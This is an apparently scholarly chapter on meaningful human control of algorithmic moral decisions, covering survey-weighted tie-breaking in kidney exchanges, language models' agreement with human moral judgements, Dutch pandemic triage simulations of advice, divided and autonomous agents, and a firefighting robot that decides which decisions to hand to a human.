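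Finding the kidney trades that produce the most transplants is far too hard to do by hand in a large pool, so exchanges in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands use algorithms. Freedman and colleagues give this difficulty as one reason for leaving a moral decision to a computer. Other decisions must be made too quickly for people, as in a self-driving car, or matter too little individually to justify asking a person, such as which advertisement to show.

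A moral decision arises when there is a tie. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor with type B, while two other patients have type B and donors with type A. The first pair can trade with either of the other pairs but not both. Two people receive kidneys either way, so a program that only counts transplants will pick a trade based on how its code happens to search, without any human judgement about who should receive the kidney. Most real exchanges give some patients priority, but according to Freedman and colleagues, committees often set these priorities in an ad hoc and opaque way.

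### Turning answers into weights

Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people, recruited online, which patient attributes a kidney policy morally ought and ought not to consider. Eighty mentioned age, which the instructions had given as an example, 53 mentioned behaviour that affects health, such as diet and drug use, and 44 mentioned other health conditions. The researchers kept these three attributes and left out dependents, which only 18 people mentioned. Leaving out race meant the system could not learn to use it directly, though subtler bias was still possible.

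A new group of 289 people then compared invented patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had consumed one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. Every participant judged all 28 possible pairs of the eight resulting profiles, which gave 8,092 choices. The survey took seven minutes on average, so participants spent an average of at most 15 seconds on each choice.

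To turn the choices into weights, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each comparison as a contest between two players. Every profile *i* has a positive weight *w*ᵢ, and the chance that a randomly selected person prefers *i* to *j* is

P(*i* preferred to *j*) = *w*ᵢ / (*w*ᵢ + *w*ⱼ).

Only the ratios between weights matter, so one weight can be set to 1. The paper illustrates the method with three imaginary patients, *a*, *b* and *c*. Of 100 people, 63 prefer *a* to *b*, 72 prefer *a* to *c*, and 58 prefer *b* to *c*. If *w*ₐ is 1, the first result requires 1 / (1 + *w*_b) = 0.63, so *w*_b is 0.37 / 0.63, or about 0.59. The second result gives *w*_c = 0.28 / 0.72, or about 0.39. With these weights, 0.59 / (0.59 + 0.39), or 60%, would prefer *b* to *c*, but only 58% did. No weights fit all three results exactly, so the software looks for the best compromise, which is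 0.57 for *b* and 0.40 for *c*.

The survey produced these weights:

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other illness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | None | 0.011 |
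| 70 | Frequent | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The patients in the third and fourth rows are a 30-year-old heavy drinker and a 70-year-old light drinker, neither with another illness. The model predicts that 0.103 / (0.103 + 0.070), or about 60%, of people would give the kidney to the younger patient.

### Breaking the tie

The adapted algorithm's first run ignores the weights and finds the largest possible number of transplants. Its second run considers only sets of trades that reach this number and picks the one whose patients have the highest total weight. Three transplants therefore always beat two, whoever the patients are. Freedman and colleagues used the weights only to break ties because nobody in the survey had compared two patients of one kind with three of another. They also warn against reading the weights as the value of a life. The first profile's weight is over four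 times the second's because most people would choose that patient, which doesn't mean that saving that patient is four times as important.

The restriction is sensible, but it is also a moral decision, and the researchers made it, not the participants. The researchers also noticed the moral problem in advance and specified how the algorithm handles every tie, so it doesn't have to recognise that a tie is morally important. This removes one of the hardest requirements of the autonomous pattern, but it is possible only because the task is so narrow.

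In 20 simulations of five years each, the original and adapted algorithms both matched about 62% of pairs. The original gave every profile roughly the same chance of a match, while the adapted one matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all of the difference was among hard-to-match pairs, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. When the researchers replaced the weights with nearly equal ones in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on), the results hardly changed.

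The public therefore mainly controls the order of the eight profiles, which doesn't show how divided people were. If a tie is between the heavy drinker of 30 and the light drinker of 70, the system always chooses the younger patient, although about 40% of people would have chosen the older one. Freedman and colleagues present the system as a proof of concept and do not recommend using these weights on real patients. They would want doctors, patients, donors and policy-makers to take part, and the profiles to include more than two ages.

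### The same question on another day

The survey asked each participant about each pair only once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) examined whether people would give the same answer if asked again. Their participants judged 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their attributes in a different order.

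The larger of two studies, which analysed 52 people, showed them six pairs of patients repeatedly. Three pairs had an obvious answer, which participants gave more than 99% of the time. Participants disagreed on the other three. In one of these, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years, while the second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. The two patients also differed in body weight and expected working hours. On the three difficult pairs, participants departed from their own usual answer 12 to 14% of the time. Only five of the 52 answered all six pairs the same way every time.

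Haste does not seem to explain this. On the pair just described, participants took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. They were least consistent when their other answers suggested that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority. This makes their preferences harder to model, because close calls are the best evidence of where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other.

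Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each person's answers from each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of possible pairs, only about six percentage points more than models of two different people. Some of that disagreement comes from the modelling, since models of an artificial participant who always followed one fixed rule agreed on only about 88%. The samples were small and American, and the participants had nothing at stake. Still, a machine trained on someone's answers from one session might decide some cases differently from one trained on the same person's answers from another.

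### What people say when they explain themselves

A survey records which patient someone chose but not why. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about their choices. Many earlier systems score a patient by multiplying each attribute by a fixed weight and adding these up. Ten interviewees reasoned in ways that don't fit this method. One considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, because losing a parent is terrible whether it happens to one child or two. An additive score counts the second child as much as the first. Others counted children only if they were young, or considered waiting time only when the patients were otherwise similar, so the importance of one attribute depended on another.

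Four people changed their minds as they talked. One first dismissed working hours as irrelevant, then began to see them as a sign of how well the patient would live after the transplant. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some of them wanted more information about the patients.

Freedman and colleagues avoided the additive assumption in their simulations by giving each profile its own weight. This works for eight profiles, but the five attributes in the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues allow 5.76 million comparisons, too many to put to the public. A designer then has to assume some formula for combining attributes, and that formula determines the outcome in cases no participant considered.

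Thirteen of the 20 interviewees thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight, often with a human making the final decision. One interviewee liked the idea of following the computer's "cold math" and not having to feel guilty. This is understandable in a member of the public, but in a hospital official it would be a failure of tracing, because the official would no longer feel answerable for the result.

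### Repeating, pooling and admitting doubt

The simplest remedy for unstable answers is to ask again. Boerstler and colleagues think a single survey is enough when the answer is clear or little depends on it, but that kidney allocation policies should not rest on studies that never check whether answers change. Repeating the questions can distinguish a firm preference from a mood, but it does not settle what to do about someone who keeps wavering. That person may be indifferent between the two patients, in which case choosing differently on different days isn't inconsistent, though the choice still matters to the patients.

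Pooling many people's answers also helps. In an invented example, 65 of 100 people really prefer patient A, and everyone gives the wrong answer one time in seven. A will get about 56 votes from people who prefer A and 5 from people who don't, for a smaller majority of 61. This depends on errors being equally common on both sides and on the majority being large enough to absorb them. In the difficult pair described above, the first patient received 52.9% of all choices, and Boerstler and colleagues doubt that such a small lead shows a real preference. Pooling can also obscure minority views, and it doesn't help a machine that is supposed to apply one person's values, like the agents in the triage experiment by Van den Bosch and colleagues.

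Keswani and colleagues suggest adding discussion to surveys, or using citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group deliberates until it reaches a shared position. This seems the most promising remedy for preserving human control, because people can change their minds before the machine acts on their views, and they can debate the formula as well as which patients should receive kidneys.

The Bradley-Terry model estimates how divided people are, but the kidney algorithm never reports it. An exchange could also use the estimate to send a tie to a committee whenever the predicted split was 60 to 40 or closer, and let the algorithm break the other ties. The committee would need time to meet, though, before the surgeons could start.

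### Asking a language model instead

In 2020, Freedman and colleagues wrote that AI systems lacked the broad, commonsense understanding of the human world that seems necessary for moral judgement across many settings. Anyone can now describe two patients to a language model and ask which should get a kidney, without running a survey, so researchers have begun to measure how closely the model's answers match human ones.

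In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave the 28 comparisons from the kidney study to several models from 2024 and 2025. All of the models agreed with the 289 participants on the two best and two worst profiles. For the profiles in between, people generally put age before drinking, while many of the models did the reverse. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. On pairs taken from Boerstler and colleagues, the models made the same choice as people when over 90% of people agreed. On several contested pairs, most models chose the patient most people had turned down.

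The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Across another 14 comparisons, 17% of human answers went against the majority, but no more than about 6% of any model's answers did. The models rarely chose to flip a coin when Dickerson and colleagues gave them that option. Further training on 3,960 decisions by 132 people raised the best model's accuracy in predicting those people's choices from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree fitted to the same data. After training, the models did express indecision, but mostly in cases where people had not hesitated, and they missed over three-quarters of the cases where people had. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern for the Moral Machine, a large online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare. Larger models follow the average human preference closely but choose with near certainty where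 people are divided, and how closely they match human preferences varies with the language of the question.

Newer models do well on broader tests. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) put 500 moral questions to people and to models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88 to 89% of them. The researchers argue that this agreement is falsely reassuring, because the models gave different reasons from people. For everyday moral cases, they measured the overlap in reasons by dividing the number of principles that two judges both cited by the number that either cited. The average was 0.35 for a person and a model, 0.42 for two people, and 0.69 for two of the leading models. People's reasons therefore differed from models' reasons only slightly more than they differed from each other's, while the models' reasons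 were much more alike. An organisation that replaced a panel of people with a panel of models would lose much of the variety in the reasons given.

Consistency is harder to judge. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that inducing an emotion could reverse up to 20% of models' yes-or-no moral judgements, though more capable models were less susceptible. Small changes in wording or order can also change a model's answer. Such changes affect people too, and according to *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), nobody has settled whether models are more sensitive to them. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which people rated models' moral advice as comparable to, or better than, that of professional ethicists. It also cites evidence that models adapt their justifications to who they appear to be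 talking to.

### Whether a match amounts to control

Suppose a language model and the survey-based algorithm chose the same patient in every tie. The algorithm would still be under more human control, because it can track changes in people's reasons. If the public came to believe that drinking should not count, a new survey would produce new weights, and the algorithm would break later ties differently. The language model might go on favouring light drinkers until somebody noticed. An exchange could instruct the model to ignore drinking, but then the control would come from the instruction, not from the model's earlier agreement with public opinion.

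A hospital board can also answer for the algorithm more easily than for a language model. The board can read the algorithm's eight weights, see that a 70-year-old light drinker ranks below a 30-year-old heavy drinker, and either defend that ranking or change it. A language model can generate reasons for its choice, but Machidon and colleagues caution that stated reasons are not evidence of what caused the output.

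Even so, the survey does not make its participants responsible for how kidneys are allocated. Each was paid a dollar to imagine giving one kidney to one of two fictional patients. They did not knowingly write a rule for a national exchange, and nobody could fairly blame them for the rule's effects. A person or board would have to adopt the weights, understand how they affect patients who are hard to match, and decide when to run the survey again. That person or board would then have most of the control, and the public's answers would be advice.

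That advice may come partly from machines. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) cites an experiment in which ChatGPT's inconsistent advice on moral dilemmas shifted users' judgements more than they realised. If people consult a chatbot before they answer a survey about kidney allocation, some of the values the exchange collects will come from the chatbot.

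## Three ways to share hospital triage in a pandemic

Researchers at TNO built a hospital simulation in which participants work with a machine in three ways. In the first, they state their values and watch the machine use them to decide who gets a bed, whereas the people who compared imaginary kidney patients never saw an algorithm act on their answers. In the second, the machine only advises them, and in the third, it decides for some of the patients. In 2021, van der Waa and colleagues published interviews with health professionals who had tried the simulation. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) used it for an experiment with lay participants, which they had run in February 2021.

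That month Dutch hospitals feared "code black", a shortage so severe that they could no longer treat everyone as usual. The government had prepared a protocol for choosing between patients on non-medical grounds, and the public was arguing about it. Hospitals never had to use the protocol.

### Sixteen patients and nine beds

The participant plays a doctor in an emergency unit and sends each patient to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. The experiment has three intensive-care beds, six ward beds and 16 patients per round, though participants don't know how many patients will come. Patients get sicker while they wait and may die before anyone decides. A card shows each patient's symptoms, fitness, age, gender, family situation and profession, with a short life story.

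Participants follow a simplified version of the official Dutch guidelines, which aim to benefit as many people as possible. For example, a health worker who caught the virus on duty has priority over an otherwise similar patient. But guidelines that favour young patients over old ones and fit patients over unfit ones don't settle the choice between a fit old patient and an unfit young one. In such cases, participants use their own values.

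### Advice, division and autonomy

The simulation includes three team design patterns. In the *advice* pattern, the agent shows statistics, such as a patient's chance of survival under each treatment, and recommends a treatment. The human decides about every patient, so control is direct.

In the *divided* arrangement, the human participant and the agent each triage some of the patients. The agent applies values the participant gave in a questionnaire and passes on cases it cannot settle, such as two patients with similar scores. The participant can also reassign patients between them. The participant therefore has direct control over the triage of their own patients and indirect control over the triage of the agent's.

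In the *autonomous* arrangement, the agent triages everyone using the values the participant stated beforehand. The participant can watch and ask for explanations but cannot change a decision, so they have only indirect, prior control. The researchers call this "supervised autonomy", which makes the human's role sound larger than it is. *Humanwashing* (2026) distinguishes a loop that only keeps a person informed from one that lets them control something, and the participant here is only in the first kind.

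The agent's scoring rule shows how much the stated values can matter. In the 2025 experiment, a patient gets 1, 2 or 3 points for mild, moderate or severe symptoms. The agent also gives each of five other characteristics a value between −1 and 1:

triage score = symptoms + (fitness + age + gender + marital status + profession) / 5.

A score of 3 or more means intensive care, a score from 2 up to 3 means the ward, and a lower score means home. Suppose a participant wants to favour older patients, women, married people and care workers. A single male librarian of 28 with moderate symptoms and low fitness scores 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, so the agent sends him home. A married nurse of 62 with the same symptoms and fitness scores 2 + 0.6 = 2.6 and gets a ward bed.

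The participant chose only whether each social factor should count and in which direction, while the researchers set the weights and the cut-offs. With those settings, the librarian would score 2.2 if his symptoms were severe, and he would go to the ward even if all three intensive-care beds were empty. In the 2021 version, when two patients had equal scores and one bed was free, the autonomous agent gave it to whoever came first. No participant had asked for this rule, which resembles the way the original kidney algorithm broke ties.

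### What health professionals said

Van der Waa and colleagues ran individual sessions of about two hours with seven health professionals in November 2020. Four had done triage as volunteers, for example with the Red Cross, and three worked in hospitals. Each triaged 16 patients alone and then worked under the advice, divided and autonomous arrangements, always in that order. They thought aloud as they worked and answered questions afterwards. On average, they rated the task's realism at about 76 out of 100.

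The professionals felt most in control when the agent gave them advice. Most felt they had enough control in this arrangement, all felt strongly responsible for the patients, and five of the seven ranked it first. Yet many changed their decision when the advice differed from their own opinion. They thought the advice represented what doctors generally do, and one remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best." The advice actually came from ten people without medical expertise, who had judged the patients as if beds were unlimited.

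The divided arrangement was faster but harder to follow. The agent might give the last intensive-care bed to one of its own patients, so five professionals felt they had to watch its patients as well as their own. Two others relied on the agent because it seemed to follow the values they had stated. (These counts are approximate, since they add up to all seven professionals but one missed this round because of a technical fault.) Everyone valued being able to overrule how the agent divided the patients. One professional left patients with the agent so that they would get care sooner.

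All seven found the autonomous arrangement uncomfortable. None felt that stating their values beforehand had given them control, even when they thought the agent was following those values. They also did not feel responsible for its decisions. Six ranked this arrangement last, and the seventh would accept it only with the right to overrule the agent. Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that people feel less in control and less responsible when they don't see the effects of their actions quickly.

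The interviews cannot show that the delay itself was to blame, because the professionals' ability to intervene also varied. Moving a patient between human and agent took effect quickly and let them intervene. The questionnaire took effect late, and in the autonomous arrangement they could not intervene. The pattern is also supposed to let people revise their values after each round, but the professionals stated theirs only once, so they could not correct their answers after seeing a mistake and watch the agent do better.

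### Why nobody read the explanations

The agents offered three kinds of explanation: how confident the agent was, which facts had counted most, and why it preferred one option to another. Afterwards all seven professionals called explanations useful, but during the task they seldom read them, mainly for lack of time. One said that reading a single explanation meant missing three other patients. Others skipped the explanations because they already trusted the agent, and one ignored them because the agent represented other doctors.

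This is a problem for designers because explanations are meant to correct misplaced trust, but people who trust an agent too much have little reason to open them. Some of the professionals asked for an explanation when they disagreed with a decision, but that helps only if they have first formed their own opinion.

Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that agents should adapt the timing and form of their explanations to how busy the human is. They also propose a new kind of explanation that shows the consequences of an instruction, such as by simulating how the agent would follow it. This seems especially useful for the autonomous arrangement, because people could see how the agent would apply their values to sample patients before the shift, when they have time to read.

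### Measuring three kinds of control

Van den Bosch and colleagues proposed three measures that could show whether a team is under meaningful human control. *Subjective control* is the control a person feels they have. *Normative control* means the person can make the team follow rules from an outside authority, such as medical guidelines. *Moral control* means the person can make the team follow the person's own values.

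The 21 participants were aged 19 to 47, with an average age of 27. All had higher education and an affinity with technology, and none worked or studied in medicine. They first triaged 16 patients alone, as a baseline, and then 16 under each arrangement, in random order.

To measure subjective control, the researchers asked participants how far they agreed with statements about keeping an overview, time pressure and the quality of their decisions. They also showed each participant four randomly chosen patients again and asked how content they were with what had happened to those patients. For normative control, a medical expert examined all 64 patients and judged which treatments complied with the guidelines, and the researchers calculated the share of decisions that complied. For moral control, each decision scored +1 if it fitted the participant's stated values, −1 if it went against them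 and 0 if it did neither.

A separate questionnaire measured *moral load*, the effort of considering and applying moral principles. Participants rated, for example, whether they had felt responsible for the patients' well-being and whether they had made choices they would be reluctant to make in real life.

| Measure | Test across conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective: self-rated control | Friedman χ²(3, N = 19) = 6.17, not significant | No difference found |
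| Subjective: contentment with decisions | Friedman χ²(3, N = 21) = 3.74, not significant | No difference found |
| Normative: compliance with guidelines | F(3, 60) = 18.79, p < .05 | Highest when divided, then with advice; autonomous no different from working alone |
| Moral: fit with stated values | F(3, 18) = 2.49, p = .09 | No difference found |
| Moral load | Friedman χ²(3, N = 19) = 9.44, p < .05 | Lower in the autonomous arrangement than in the other three conditions |
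| Surviving patients | F(3, 18) = 33.7, p < .01 | More with advice or division than in the autonomous arrangement |

The Friedman test ranks each person's ratings across the conditions and checks whether some conditions consistently rank higher. With four conditions, the statistic must exceed about 7.8 to be significant at the 5% level, so the conditions differ significantly in moral load but not in self-rated control.

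### What the results support

The paper's abstract states that participants "were able to exercise more control" with advice or division, but neither direct measure of felt control supports this. Other questions showed that participants liked the autonomous arrangement least (χ²(2, N = 21) = 10.3) and found it the least believable (χ²(2, N = 21) = 9.46). The paper reports both results as p < .001, although these χ² values correspond to p-values of about .006 and .009. The arrangements did not differ in how difficult participants found them.

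A sample of 21 people can miss a moderate effect, so participants may have felt more in control in some conditions than in others, even though the study found no difference. The questions were also imperfect. Van den Bosch and colleagues admit that someone could believe the beds were well distributed while having had no say in it. The professionals in the interviews described large differences, perhaps because an interviewer could ask what they meant.

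The result for normative control is stronger but harder to interpret. Only 54% of all decisions complied with the guidelines, partly because there were too few beds to comply every time. Compliance was lowest when participants worked alone, but everyone did that first, so practice may explain part of the later improvement. Compliance was also higher in the divided arrangement than in the autonomous one. Practice cannot explain that difference, because the order of the two was random, and neither can the agent alone, because it used the same kind of scoring rule in both. Perhaps the agent handled the clear cases and left people more time for the difficult ones, but the experiment did not test this. The researchers call compliance a weak measure of control, because a team can follow the rules by coincidence.

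The measure of moral control did not work. Average scores were close to zero in every condition, ranging from −0.22 when decisions were divided between the person and the agent to 0.12 when the agent gave advice. The average was −0.14 when the agent acted autonomously, even though it used the participants' answers in its calculations. A measure that missed values the researchers had programmed into the agent was unlikely to detect them in a person's choices.

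The scoring may explain some of this. Each stated preference moves a patient's triage score by at most 0.2 points, while one step in symptom severity moves it by a full point. The measure also counts sending a married patient home as violating a preference for married patients, even if the patient has mild symptoms and needs no bed. Van den Bosch and colleagues blame their questionnaire, in which people gave opinions about age or marriage in the abstract. They now think people should express their values by reacting to situations, which is closer to the method used in the kidney survey.

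Of the measures of participants' experience, moral load gave the clearest result. It was lower in the autonomous arrangement than when participants worked alone (Z = −2.48, p < .05), with advice (Z = −2.86, p < .01) or with divided patients (Z = −2.91, p < .01). The other three conditions did not differ from each other, so there is no sign that advice reduced moral load. With a strict correction for six comparisons, the difference from working alone would no longer be significant, but the other two would still be.

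A lower moral load may spare a doctor some distress, but it can also mean that the doctor no longer feels responsible for the patients, since one of the four statements used to measure it is about that feeling. Part of the effect also comes from the questions themselves, because people who make no choices can't feel uncomfortable about them.

The survival figures come from a simple model of illness that the researchers do not claim is medically valid. The figures measure how well each team used the simulated beds, but they do not predict which team would save more people in a real hospital.

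All the compliance results also depend on one expert, an ambulance nurse with over 20 years of experience. Nobody checked whether a second expert would have agreed. He judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were free. If a participant sent a severely ill but fit patient to the ward to keep the last intensive-care bed for someone sicker, this counted as a violation, though it might save a life later. Van den Bosch and colleagues believe that many participants planned ahead like this, which the agent could not do. If so, the measure counted some of the participants' best decisions as violations.

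Lay participants also had to learn triage while getting used to the agent. Trained doctors might control the agent better, though the interviews suggest that training does not prevent people from deferring to it. The experiment therefore shows that the division of work can change moral load and compliance in this task, but not which arrangement a hospital should choose. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines questionnaires with behavioural measures for drivers of partially automated cars. Later triage studies could also measure behaviour, such as how often people overrule the agent and whether they are right to do so.

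### Control with no human in the loop

Before conducting their interviews, van der Waa and colleagues argued that a team can be under meaningful human control even if agents take every action during the work. The team's behaviour has to match ethical guidelines and human moral values, and people have to experience control. They might do so because they instructed the agents beforehand and can see them comply. The tracking condition also allows control to be indirect.

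The results of the autonomous arrangement counted against this claim. The professionals felt they had no control. The agent followed the guidelines less often than teams that included a human, and nobody could show that it followed the participants' values. Van den Bosch and colleagues think the evidence suggests that prior control contributes little to meaningful human control.

That conclusion goes too far, because the participants had so little prior control. They answered a few questions about four social factors, and the researchers decided the rest. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* gives an example of broader control without constant supervision, in which humans control a mission's purpose, its operating boundaries and its morally significant classifications. Neither study tried giving a triage team that kind of control, which would let the team set its own cut-offs, test them on past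 patients and revise them after each shift.

People probably don't have to *feel* in control, either. The professionals felt in control while they changed their decisions to match the opinions of ten laypeople, so the feeling is poor evidence of actual control. It is also not part of the tracking condition. The better argument for taking the feeling seriously is practical. In the autonomous arrangement, four of the seven professionals had little motivation to supervise the agent, and supervisors who stop watching will not notice when the agent's instructions need changing.

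### Advice from a biased agent

The advice arrangement leaves every decision to the human, but this protects patients from a faulty agent only if the human notices the fault. *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* (Van der Stigchel, 2021) tested this with pandemic triage. Participants worked with either a biased or an unbiased agent that gave advice without explanations. They did not correct for the bias, so it carried over into the team's decisions. *Intelligent decision support in medical triage* (Van der Stigchel, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) presents this as a challenge to the common proposal to prevent bias by keeping a human in the loop. Explanations might have helped, but only if participants had read them under time pressure.

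Changing the form of the advice may be more effective. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked clinicians and non-experts whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health emergency. According to *Just Following AI Orders*, another presentation of this research, their decisions were unbiased without advice. When a biased algorithm recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the algorithm only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased.

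For triage, this suggests that an agent should show a patient's chances of survival but not recommend a bed. The health professionals might welcome that, since five of them missed having the statistics when they moved from the advice arrangement to the divided one. The statistics could be biased too, but people would at least have to reach their own conclusion.

A biased agent may continue to influence people's decisions after it is removed. In three experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people classified images with the help of an AI system that made systematic errors. They kept making the same errors after they stopped working with it, including on new material. This is a problem whenever a human is expected to take over from a failing machine, because the human may have learned the machine's mistakes.

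### Who gets the blame

If a patient dies after a wrong decision, other people will judge who was responsible, whatever the doctor or nurse felt at the time. *In the loop, out of sync*, an anonymised 2026 conference abstract, reports two online experiments on these judgements. Participants read about an AI triage system that wrongly gave a patient low priority, which led to a preventable death. They rated the responsibility of the AI system, the nurse who operated it, the hospital's IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

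The first experiment, with 260 people, varied whether the nurse was in, on or out of the loop. Participants assigned the AI system about the same share of responsibility in all three cases. Ratings for the nurse, the IT staff and the board were almost the same whether the nurse had to authorise decisions (in the loop) or could only step in (on the loop). Taking her out of the loop changed the ratings of all three (p < .001). The nurse's rating changed by more than 1.39 standard deviations, and those of the IT staff and the board by more than 0.73. This suggests that people blame a nurse much less when she could not have intervened.

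The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions. Participants held the IT staff and the board somewhat more responsible when the system did not meet them, but their ratings of the nurse and the AI system did not detectably change. The effect was small by the usual standards, accounting for about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board, although the abstract calls it "pronounced".

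This pattern of blame is how a moral crumple zone forms, though lay reactions to short written stories don't show whether the blame is fair. In the divided arrangement, a professional is on the loop for the agent's patients, able to step in but not required to approve each decision. The health professionals felt responsible mainly for their own decisions, but the public appears to blame someone who could have stepped in about as much as someone who gave approval. A hospital that gives a nurse the power to overrule an agent should tell her before her shift that she may be blamed for its decisions, and give her few enough patients that she has time to overrule it.

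## A firefighting robot that decides which decisions go to a human

In the divided triage arrangement, the agent passed a case to the human when two patients had similar scores. A machine could instead make decisions when little is morally at stake and pass the more serious ones to a human. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, built a simulated firefighting robot that does this and tested it with 72 people. They worked with the Rotterdam fire brigade, which sends a remote-controlled robot into buildings too dangerous for its firefighters.

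The robot watches for moral decisions, as in the coactive pattern from *Allocation of moral decision-making in human-agent teams*, but here the human also watches for them and can overrule the robot at any time.

### Four decisions in a burning building

The participant supervises the robot on a two-dimensional map of 14 offices, some of them on fire, with injured people inside. The building can burn for 150 simulated minutes before it collapses. Each simulated minute lasts six seconds, so the task takes at most 15 minutes. The robot explores the offices, puts out fires and brings out people with mild injuries.

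Four kinds of decision come up. Every 20 minutes, four times in all, the team must choose between searching for people and concentrating on the fires. When the robot finds someone mildly injured in a burning office, it can put out the fire first or evacuate the person first. Falling iron may block the exit while the robot fights the fire, and the fire may spread while it evacuates the person. After 30 minutes, the team decides whether to send in firefighters to look for the source of the fire. When the robot finds someone critically injured, the team decides whether to send in firefighters to rescue them, which means weighing the victim's life against the firefighters' safety.

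The screen shows six features of the situation: the time until the building collapses, the temperature relative to a safety threshold, the number of victims, how fast the smoke is spreading, whether anyone has found the source of the fire, and how far the victim is from it. At each decision, the robot sends a message with the options, its prediction of how morally sensitive the decision is, and whether the robot or the participant will decide. The participant can take over a decision the robot has kept, or return one it has handed over.

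### From survey answers to a rule

The researchers needed human ratings to predict moral sensitivity. Expert firefighters first named the features they considered most important for each kind of decision. The researchers then described two versions of each decision to 54 survey participants, who rated its moral sensitivity from 0 (not morally sensitive) to 6 (extremely sensitive). Participants also said what changes would have raised or lowered their rating, and how comfortable they would be with the robot making the decision. The survey produced 1,153 data points.

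Fifty-four people rating two versions of four decisions can give at most 432 direct ratings, so most of the data must come from their follow-up answers about imagined changes. In both versions of the rescue decision, the building would collapse in 30 minutes. Nobody was shown a building with 60 or 10 minutes left, so the robot's predictions for those times depend on what participants said would change their minds.

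The researchers fitted a linear regression for each kind of decision, which is an equation that adds up the effects of the features. For sending in a firefighter to rescue someone, it is

sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.050*R* − 1.91*T* − 0.48*D*,

where *R* is the number of minutes until collapse, *T* is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold and 0 if it is above, and *D* is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 if not.

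The last term is surprising because a victim near the fire makes the decision *less* sensitive. Perhaps participants thought the right choice was clearer in that case. Similarly, the equation for locating the source gives a lower prediction for a temperature above the safety threshold than for one close to it. If participants did rate clearer choices as less sensitive, the ratings partly measure how hard a decision is, and a decision with an obvious answer could get a low rating even though someone's life depends on it.

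A further regression showed that participants' comfort with letting the robot decide turned negative at a sensitivity of 4.2. Verhagen and colleagues treated this as the appropriate threshold for handing a decision to a human, and gave their two robots thresholds on either side of it. The less autonomous robot hands over a decision if the predicted sensitivity is above 3.5, and the more autonomous one does so only above 5.0.

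Suppose the robot finds a critically injured man 40 minutes before the building will collapse. The temperature is above the safety threshold, and he is far from the source of the fire. The predicted sensitivity is 6.47 − 0.050 × 40 = 4.47. The less autonomous robot asks the human whether to send in a firefighter, while the more autonomous one decides for itself. With more or less time left, the robots would agree:

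| Minutes until collapse | Predicted sensitivity | Less autonomous robot (3.5) | More autonomous robot (5.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 2.97 | Decides itself | Decides itself |
| 40 | 4.47 | Asks the human | Decides itself |
| 20 | 5.47 | Asks the human | Asks the human |

The survey determines only whether the robot or a human makes each decision. When the robot decides, it follows firefighting guidelines that the researchers programmed into it. In the kidney algorithm, by contrast, the public's answers determined which patient came first.

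### Two robots and three explanations

The experiment had a 3 × 2 mixed design, in which every participant did one task with each robot but received only one of three kinds of explanation. The first group got the basic message. The second also saw a chart of how much each feature had contributed to the predicted sensitivity. The third saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option, which the researchers had written in advance.

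Verhagen and colleagues registered eight hypotheses before the experiment. Two concern "capacity trust", trust that the robot is competent and reliable, and two concern "moral trust", trust that it is ethical and sincere. Agreement means leaving the robot's allocation of a decision unchanged.

| Hypothesis | Outcome | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity trust is higher in the less autonomous robot | Not confirmed | 0.11 |
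| Explaining consequences lowers capacity trust in the more autonomous robot | Not confirmed | 0.03 (interaction) |
| Moral trust is higher in the less autonomous robot | Confirmed | 0.36 |
| Moral trust in the more autonomous robot is highest with the basic message and lowest with consequences | Not confirmed | 0.05 (interaction) |
| When both robots explain consequences, people agree less with the more autonomous one | Partly confirmed | 0.63 (autonomy) |
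| People agree less with the more autonomous robot if it explains consequences | Partly confirmed | 0.34 (explanation) |
| People have more meaningful control over the less autonomous robot | Confirmed | 0.26 |
| People have more meaningful control if the robots explain consequences | Not confirmed | 0.21 |

An interaction here means that the effect of the explanation depends on which robot gives it. The paper does not name its measure of effect size, so the figures are most useful for comparing with each other.

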